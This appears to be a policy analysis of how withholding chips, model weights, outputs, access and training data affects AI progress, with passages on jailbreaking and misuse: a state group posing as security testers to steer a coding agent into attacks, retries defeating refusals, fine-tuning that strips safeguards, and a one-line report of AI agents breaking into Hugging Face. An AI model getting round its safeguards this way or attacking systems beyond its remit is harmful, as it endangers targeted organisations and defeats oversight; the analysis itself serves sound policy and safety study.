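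Running models also takes compute, and copying a model reduces that need much less than it reduces the compute needed for training. A Chinese company that distilled or stole a leading model would still need chips to serve it to millions of customers or to run thousands of copies on research. The new rule's threshold is low enough to cover large rentals for these purposes. The controls might therefore limit how widely China can use advanced AI even if they hardly affect how capable its best model is.

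### Early signs in Chinese releases

Two Chinese developers have reported or expect delays. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, and the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One insider expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, about half a year after the January release that the usual schedule implies.

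These reports are weaker evidence about the rule than they seem. They come from anonymous sources, and because they were published within days of the rule taking effect, they are mostly predictions. Z.ai's schedule began to slip before the rule could have had much effect, and one source attributed the slip partly to American companies' measures against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the anti-distillation measures to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of rented compute to affect mainly the large training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, most of the rule's effect should appear during 2027.

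Moonshot is also atypical. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, so the rule could deprive it of far more than a third of its compute. Larger companies are better protected. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, and they will get the best Chinese ones first. Even so, Tencent's president said that less access to advanced compute could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said that the company might scale back its data centre plans. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai are most at risk, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investment. A national average delay of seven months could therefore combine a short delay for some companies with the failure of others, including some that have produced China's best models.

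Developers are already looking for alternatives. Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. According to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, others are exploring rentals in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious links to China, but insiders doubt they will find clusters big enough to train new models.

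### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main argument against the controls is that they help China's own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US lawmakers that banning all sales would push China to develop its own chips faster (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but others partly agree. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects the rental rule to slow innovation at Chinese AI companies while Chinese chipmakers gain "the whole Chinese market" (Pak, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, 2026).

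Market share is a poor measure of Chinese chipmakers' progress under export controls, because it rises when imports fall as well as when domestic output grows. Huawei supplied about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. If Chinese companies sold 40 chips and foreign companies sold 60, the domestic share would be 40 per cent. Cutting foreign sales to 5 would raise that share to 89 per cent, even if Chinese companies sold no more chips than before. UBS's forecast is therefore compatible with fast growth in domestic output or with no growth.

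Production data show more directly how much China can make. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about SMIC's capacity for advanced chips, which it estimates would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. A die is the part of a chip that calculates, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. China's main producer of this memory, CXMT, has begun making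 a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Memory could therefore limit Chinese production even if SMIC had capacity to spare.

It is also unclear how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking is due to the controls. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, Beijing blocked most imports to protect demand for Chinese processors, so Chinese chipmakers would probably have had a protected market even without the controls. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that selling H200s would increase China's total compute while doing little to slow its domestic chip effort. The controls could still help Chinese chipmakers by making Chinese developers more willing to adapt their software to domestic chips. Many developers prefer Nvidia's chips and would have less reason to switch if they could keep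 renting them.

The best test will be whether a Chinese developer can train a leading model mainly on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

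Scarcity may also encourage Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Shortly after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the controls caused the improvement, because every developer wants to save compute. Chinese developers also often publish their models, so their American competitors can use any better design with more chips.

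The controls could eventually help China if they make its remaining compute grow fast enough. Suppose again that the rule removes a third of a supply that would have doubled every year. If the loss spurred China to expand the rest 2.25-fold a year, its compute would catch up with where it would have been without the rule after about three and a half years. If the rest grew 2.5-fold a year, it would catch up in less than two. After that, China would have more compute than it would have had without the rule. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2029 can therefore accept much of Huang's argument and still favour the controls, but the argument is more worrying for those who expect the advances in the 2030s.

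## What changes if model weights, outputs or access are withheld?

Chip controls limit the computing power available to developers. Governments and companies can also withhold finished models. They can stop developers from publishing weights, stop rivals from training on a closed model's outputs (distillation), or stop some customers from using the strongest hosted models.

The leading developer keeps its own models, so withholding weights, outputs or access mainly affects how soon others get similar capabilities, and on whose terms. Without open weights, customers depend on hosted models, whose providers can monitor them and refuse their requests. Blocking distillation should not affect ordinary customers. Customers who lose access to a hosted model can no longer use it or distil it.

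### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of what a ban on open weights would achieve usually start from the lag, the time until an open model matches a closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it as the time between an open model's release and the earlier date when a closed model first scored at least as high. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The strongest closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was further ahead than that suggests, scoring 60 on the index used for this comparison against 51 for GLM-5.2.

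Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open one came out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the samples. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025.

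The 5 per cent rule makes the open models' lag look shorter. If an open model has to score higher than the closed model, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

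The gap also looks longer when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, open developers would need about eight months to match the best closed models available at a given time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main source on cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists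 a later estimate for the successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open models | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
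| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. The October figure may mean that it has stopped narrowing, although Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

Most of these estimates probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's scores show the same pattern in software engineering. On a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87, but on a test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 61. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so an index can't include them.

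A lag in months can also hide a large difference on hard tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a British and American assessment that July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was given 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and did not use any of them to run code of its own choosing. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

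### What a lag says about a ban

The lag between open and closed models indicates how soon a ban on open weights would have to start. If open models are six months behind, a capability that closed models gain today becomes public in six months, so a ban would have to start before then to withhold it. The table shows what different bans would do, assuming that nobody steals or leaks the weights and that developers publish withheld models as soon as a ban ends.

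| Who stops publishing | Period of the ban | Capability becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Month 6 | None |
| Everyone | Months 3–24 | Month 24 | 18 months |
| Everyone | Months 8–24 | Month 6 | None |
| All but one developer, which is 12 months behind | Months 3–24 | Month 12 | 6 months |

The delay caused by a worldwide ban on publishing model weights would depend on how long the ban lasted, which cannot be inferred from the lag. Under a partial ban, the delay would depend on how far behind the best remaining publisher was. An American ban alone would change little, because the best open models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8, about 11 points less than the Chinese model Kimi K2.6.

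A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can stop developers from releasing a better open model, but users can keep adapting the best existing one to new tasks. The measured lag also depends on present conditions, including chip controls and distillation, so it could lengthen or shorten for reasons unrelated to a ban.

China may itself restrict publication. In October 2026 two of its ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The criteria for large models include training compute of $10^{26}$ operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The compute threshold would cover fewer models, since Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's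 earlier Kimi K2.5 took only $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

The controls would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models that they could no longer download. The rules are less clear about weights posted online. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters have had to register such technologies since 16 October, and licensing one abroad triggers the requirement. Open models usually come with a licence, so posting their weights online might trigger it too. If China held back only its largest models, the open-weight lag would probably grow, while smaller models kept coming out.

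### How much misuse do published weights add?

Marginal-risk analysis compares the misuse expected if a developer publishes a model's weights with the misuse expected if it doesn't. Suppose a criminal group could carry out 5 successful attacks a year with ordinary hacking tools, 8 with a closed model whose provider sometimes catches the group, and 12 with the weights of the same model. Publishing the weights would add 4 attacks a year, or none if the weights of an equally capable model were already public.

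Criminals and spies also misuse closed models, so a comparison with open models should account for this. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as security testers to trick Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, whereas the developer of an open model can't monitor or ban someone who runs it privately.

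A model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but helped with all ten exploit-development tasks, and anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after a few retries. Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

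In Epoch AI's October work on the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This is evidence of what an attacker could do with open weights. It doesn't measure the marginal risk, which also depends on how many attackers would try and how many would have succeeded with a closed model or by hand.

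Hardware limits who can use the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is more than most criminals own, though they might rent the chips. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to match a given frontier model, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they did so within a year.

Judging each open model release separately can understate their combined risk. If every new model adds one attack, no single release seems to matter, but ten releases add ten attacks. A government choosing a policy should therefore compare a future in which developers keep publishing models with one in which they stop.

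The analysis also has to subtract attacks that open weights help to prevent. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. If he is right, the same weights could help a well-staffed technology company and harm a hospital, and an average over both would hide the difference.

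### Can developers stop distillation?

Washington's main concern about distillation is that Chinese developers are using American models without permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways they can use a stronger model's answers. The model can write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning for another model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, or grade the answers of a model in training. A strong grader becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A weak model can check a sum, but it takes a capable one to judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another programming language.

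Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. CNAS argues that even a third of this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

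CNAS also argues that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce compute, because the answers are generated on American servers. The saving is probably small. Generating text takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time would need about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations to produce 400 billion tokens, or around half a per cent of Kimi K2.5's training compute. Even if the developer had to throw away nine answers in ten, the figure would rise to only about 5 per cent. The main benefit of distillation must then be the quality of the answers, which the developer's own weaker model might not match however much compute it used.

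Nobody outside these companies can measure the benefit of distillation well. A clean test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the data were available. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, but this could reflect distillation, a decision to concentrate on skills that sell, or both. CNAS reasons that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it didn't help them. Their investment shows that they expected a benefit, but not how large it was. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3.

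American developers check customers' identities, look for suspicious traffic, filter prompts and hide their models' reasoning. They have exposed several campaigns this way, but CNAS doubts these defences are enough. Resellers spread requests over thousands of accounts and mix them with ordinary traffic, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A large reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

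No single company sees a whole distillation campaign, because customers can reach the same model through its developer, cloud providers or services that route requests among them. Cloud providers promise customers privacy, and developers worry that sharing data with competitors would break antitrust or communications law. CNAS recommends official guidance that such sharing is legal, a shared database of suspicious signals, and sanctions on the resellers and eventually on the Chinese developers. But resellers can reopen under new names, so these measures would probably make distillation more expensive without ending it.

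In comments to VOA, Kyle Chan predicted that blocking distillation would affect intermediate releases first, while a compute shortage would mainly affect flagship models. His prediction follows from the order in which developers build a model. Distilled answers are most immediately useful in post-training, which a developer can repeat to improve a model between flagship releases. A new flagship needs a large, compute-intensive pre-training run.

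The division isn't strict. CNAS notes that developers also use distilled data in pre-training, and that skills gained in post-training can feed into the next generation's pre-training data. If so, successfully blocking distillation would eventually weaken flagship models too. In a race model, it would reduce diffusion from leader to follower, but the size of the reduction is a guess. The lags measured in 2026 already include any effect of distillation.

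### The licence requirement on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could receive the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

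Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, describe what followed in their draft paper. Reports suggest the government acted because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards. Later in July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

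Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Ten days before the letter, CNAS had written that the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't consider answering a customer's requests to be covered by its export rules. The government published neither the letter nor any criteria for when it would act again.

Nineteen days are too few to show how a long cut-off would affect AI progress. The exemption for employees suggests one way such a rule could slow the leader itself. A developer that uses its best models for research would get less help from them if its foreign staff couldn't access them.

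### What allies and defenders lose

The security argument for the letter is that Mythos-class models are dangerous if misused. Anthropic reported that an early version had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models, before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. Restricting access to the closed models would help by keeping attackers from using them in the meantime.

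Only defenders with access get this preparation time. If open models are six months behind, an approved American institution can use the closed model for six months before attackers have an equivalent. A hospital in a country without access gets the capability at the same time as attackers, and may take longer to put it to use. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that whole countries could lose access to frontier models for defence while attackers kept near-frontier models through open weights and fraudulent accounts.

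Some evidence suggests that defenders would be worse off without these tools. In 2025, a Google AI agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. Security companies report that AI has cut investigations from hours to minutes. IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach, although such organisations are probably better run in other ways too. Losing access also interrupts ordinary business. Companies that had built Fable or Mythos into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

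A country that loses access can still run the best open model, so the open-weight lag roughly measures both the country's loss and the time before attackers catch up. A model some months behind is often good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding what to patch first. The loss is greater for finding difficult flaws. In the July assessment, the leading American models completed the simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded once.

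The fallback also needs hardware, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost each country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They think a government with little money would gain more from basic security than from training its own models, because the AI-driven attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

The letter may prove to be an exception, since the government partly reversed it within weeks, but allies have a reason to look for other suppliers as long as the United States can cut them off, even if it never does so again. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but Europe still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could deny the service in a crisis. President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that being able to "turn off the switch" would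 also hurt American AI companies. By sending such a letter, Washington therefore risks pushing customers towards Chinese open models, over which it has no control.

Some of this harm is avoidable. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments publish their criteria, consult allies in advance and keep access open for national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders. That would preserve most of the preparation time while still keeping the models from the general public, though each extra user adds an account that an attacker could steal or misuse.

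A ban on open weights would make losing access to hosted models more damaging, because open models are the fallback. In July, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and China's draft controls could also limit their supply. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store copies of lawfully obtained weights, and to keep the hardware to run them, instead of relying on a download site or a hosting company.

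## What changes if training data is withheld?

A developer can lose access to training text in general, or only to text on one dangerous subject. Losing text in general could slow all AI progress, but experiments suggest that a developer could lose half of its text with little effect on model performance. Removing text on one subject hardly affects a model's general ability. It can keep the model from learning dangerous facts, although the model can still use those facts if someone puts them in the prompt.

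Neither the AI Futures Project's timeline model nor Whitfill and colleagues' model includes data as an input that someone could withhold, so neither can be used to estimate how long losing data would delay AI. The available evidence comes from forecasts of how much text exists and from experiments on fairly small models.

### When public text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when a single training run would use all the useful public text that people have written. The 2024 revision estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that developers would keep only 10 to 40 per cent of this text after removing the poor-quality material, and that training several times on the text they keep would be as useful as having three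 to five times as much of it. These adjustments give the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use up the supply in 2028, with a likely range from 2026 to 2032. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 8B model on 36 trillion tokens, which fits one year's growth from 15 trillion.

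Training text would run out about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. Private messages and closed social media platforms would add about a year and a half, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use most of this text, for reasons of privacy, law and quality. New writing doesn't help much, because web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out.

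Because demand grows so fast, withholding part of the supply changes the date only slightly. If a restriction removes a share $s$ of all usable text, the rest runs out sooner by

$$12 \times \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-s)\right)}{\ln 2.4} \text{ months}$$

Withholding 8 per cent of the training data brings forward the date when developers run out of new text by one month, and withholding half brings it forward by nine and a half months. After that date, developers can still train on the text they already have.

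### How much repetition can replace

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what a second or tenth pass over the same text is worth. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data $D'$, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

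Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The constant $R^{*}$, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports an experiment in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times over. The three passes after the first are repeats, so $R = 3$ and the bracket comes to 3.72, which means the four passes should be worth about 164 billion fresh tokens. The model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

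The table applies the formula to a developer that planned to use each token once but loses part of its text, so it repeats the rest until it has trained on the planned number of tokens.

| Share of text withheld | Passes over the rest | Effective data, relative to the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 98% |
| 75% | 4 | 93% |
| 90% | 10 | 78% |
| 95% | 20 | 59% |
| 99% | 100 | 16% |

A developer that already repeats its text can make up for less of a loss by repeating it more. If it had planned four passes and lost half its text, it would need eight passes to train on the same amount, and its effective data would fall by 11 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a developer that had planned one pass.

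The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. In the formula, repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

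$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant. Large models trained on little text suffer most. Muennighoff and colleagues' model had about 0.2 parameters per unique token, and four passes did it almost no harm. In a later experiment, a model with 0.6 parameters per token began to get worse after three passes. By this formula, its penalty at any given number of passes would be three times as large.

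Lovelace and colleagues also found ways to reduce the damage. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training, cut the penalty by about 70 per cent. Developers with compute to spare can also do better by training a larger model for fewer passes. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes clearly beat the one that the 2023 formula recommends, which has 950 million parameters and trains for seven passes. These experiments used at most 6 billion unique tokens, so nobody knows how well the penalty formula describes training runs thousands of times larger.

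### Text written by models

Instead of repeating a document, a developer can have a model rewrite it. If a stronger model does the rewriting, this is a form of distillation, so the results don't show what a developer could do with its own data alone. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite the same text as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and mathematical explanations. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, which they used to teach the first model how to rewrite.

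Models trained on a mix of original and rewritten text beat the best models trained on the originals alone at every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest size, the share of rewritten text that worked best rose from 13 per cent at the smallest compute budget to 71 per cent at the largest. Rewrites always helped in mathematics and coding, but helped in general question answering only at larger compute budgets.

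Rewriting also uses compute. Roberts and colleagues calculate that when rewrites make up 71 per cent of the training text, producing them takes about a third of the total compute. A developer with plenty of chips can therefore make up for missing text more easily than one that is short of both. The rewrites also have to stay close to the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on unconstrained AI-generated text lose the rarer parts of what people wrote.

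*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) goes further in substituting compute for data. It combines repeated training on the same text, stronger protection against memorising, larger models and ensembles, in which several separately trained models predict together. With unlimited compute, this combination would reach the same loss as the usual method with 5.17 times less text. The estimate comes from experiments with 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what leading developers use, though the fitted trends suggest that the gain would persist with more text.

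Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, but mainly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of human text would therefore probably do less harm to coding ability than to knowledge of specialised facts, which a model cannot discover by practising.

### Training without sites that refuse

Website owners already withhold some text. They can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, but this is a request and doesn't block them. Large and reputable sites refuse more often than others. According to earlier studies collected in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that contribute the most text to three training collections had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared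 with 9 per cent of misinformation sites.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how these refusals affect the models trained on what remains. They took a collection of educational web text and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8 per cent. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced version. For a third model, they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 per cent.

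*The Common Pile v0.1* describes a much stricter test that used only text in the public domain or under an open licence. The sources include scientific papers, patents, government documents, computer code and Wikipedia. The table compares each restricted model with unrestricted ones that had the same training budget. The two projects used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

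| Text used | Parameters | Training tokens | Average score | Score without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sites that refuse crawlers | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| The same, and no news publishers | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| Openly licensed only | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| Openly licensed only | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 |
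| Openly licensed only | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 51.6–58.8 |

Respecting refusals made no measurable difference to general ability. The restricted model's small lead in the first row comes from one of ten benchmarks, and without it the unrestricted model would be slightly ahead. But the experiment tests a change in the mix of text more than a shortage, because each model trained on 100 billion tokens. A developer that needs all the text it can find would also have less text to train on.

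The removal was also incomplete, because other sites republish news articles. The share of documents containing a passage that matched the *New York Times* fell by only a quarter. In the terms used for chip controls, publishers' refusals have low reach.

Withholding data reduced specialised knowledge more. Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, with and without text from medical sites that refuse crawlers. Adding the medical text raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The biomedical research score did not improve in a shorter training run, so the effect may depend on how much the model has already learned.

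The third row of the table is the fairest comparison for the openly licensed models, because only the training text differed. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web text, scored almost three points higher. The larger openly licensed models look better partly because they are compared with models from 2023 and 2024, when developers often chose their text less carefully. They did well in coding and academic knowledge but poorly in everyday common sense, perhaps because few hobby sites and personal blogs have open licences. Qwen3 8B scored 71.3 on the same benchmarks, but it trained on at least 18 times as many tokens, so the gap reflects both more text and more compute.

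An open-licence rule would affect the largest models most. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, contains roughly 460 billion unique tokens after filtering. Training on them four times would be as useful as training once on 1.7 trillion unique tokens. If a model needs 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train one efficiently with about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. A leading developer limited to this text would have to rely heavily on further repetition, rewritten text and reinforcement learning, and would probably fall behind. The shortage would ease somewhat over time, since about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later.

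When a website refuses crawlers, the refusal usually applies only to future visits, so developers keep the copies they already have. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers instead deleted older copies from sites that now refuse. Some publishers refuse everyone except a paying partner. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other developers. Such refusals hold back smaller developers more than leading ones, which can afford to pay and may have collected the text years ago.

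### Removing one dangerous subject

Developers can also remove text from the training data to keep a model ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of training, 550 billion tokens, but filtered the text differently.

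The filter first flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of biological words such as "pathogen". The strict version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version ran the flagged documents in the final phase through a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

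O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. A model can score 46 per cent on it by always choosing the longest option, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

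The filter's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can remove most existing safeguards from an open-weight model in a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated articles did not bring back the filtered knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

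This resistance might not hold against a well-funded attacker, who could fine-tune the model for much longer. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train the model. The model was also small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

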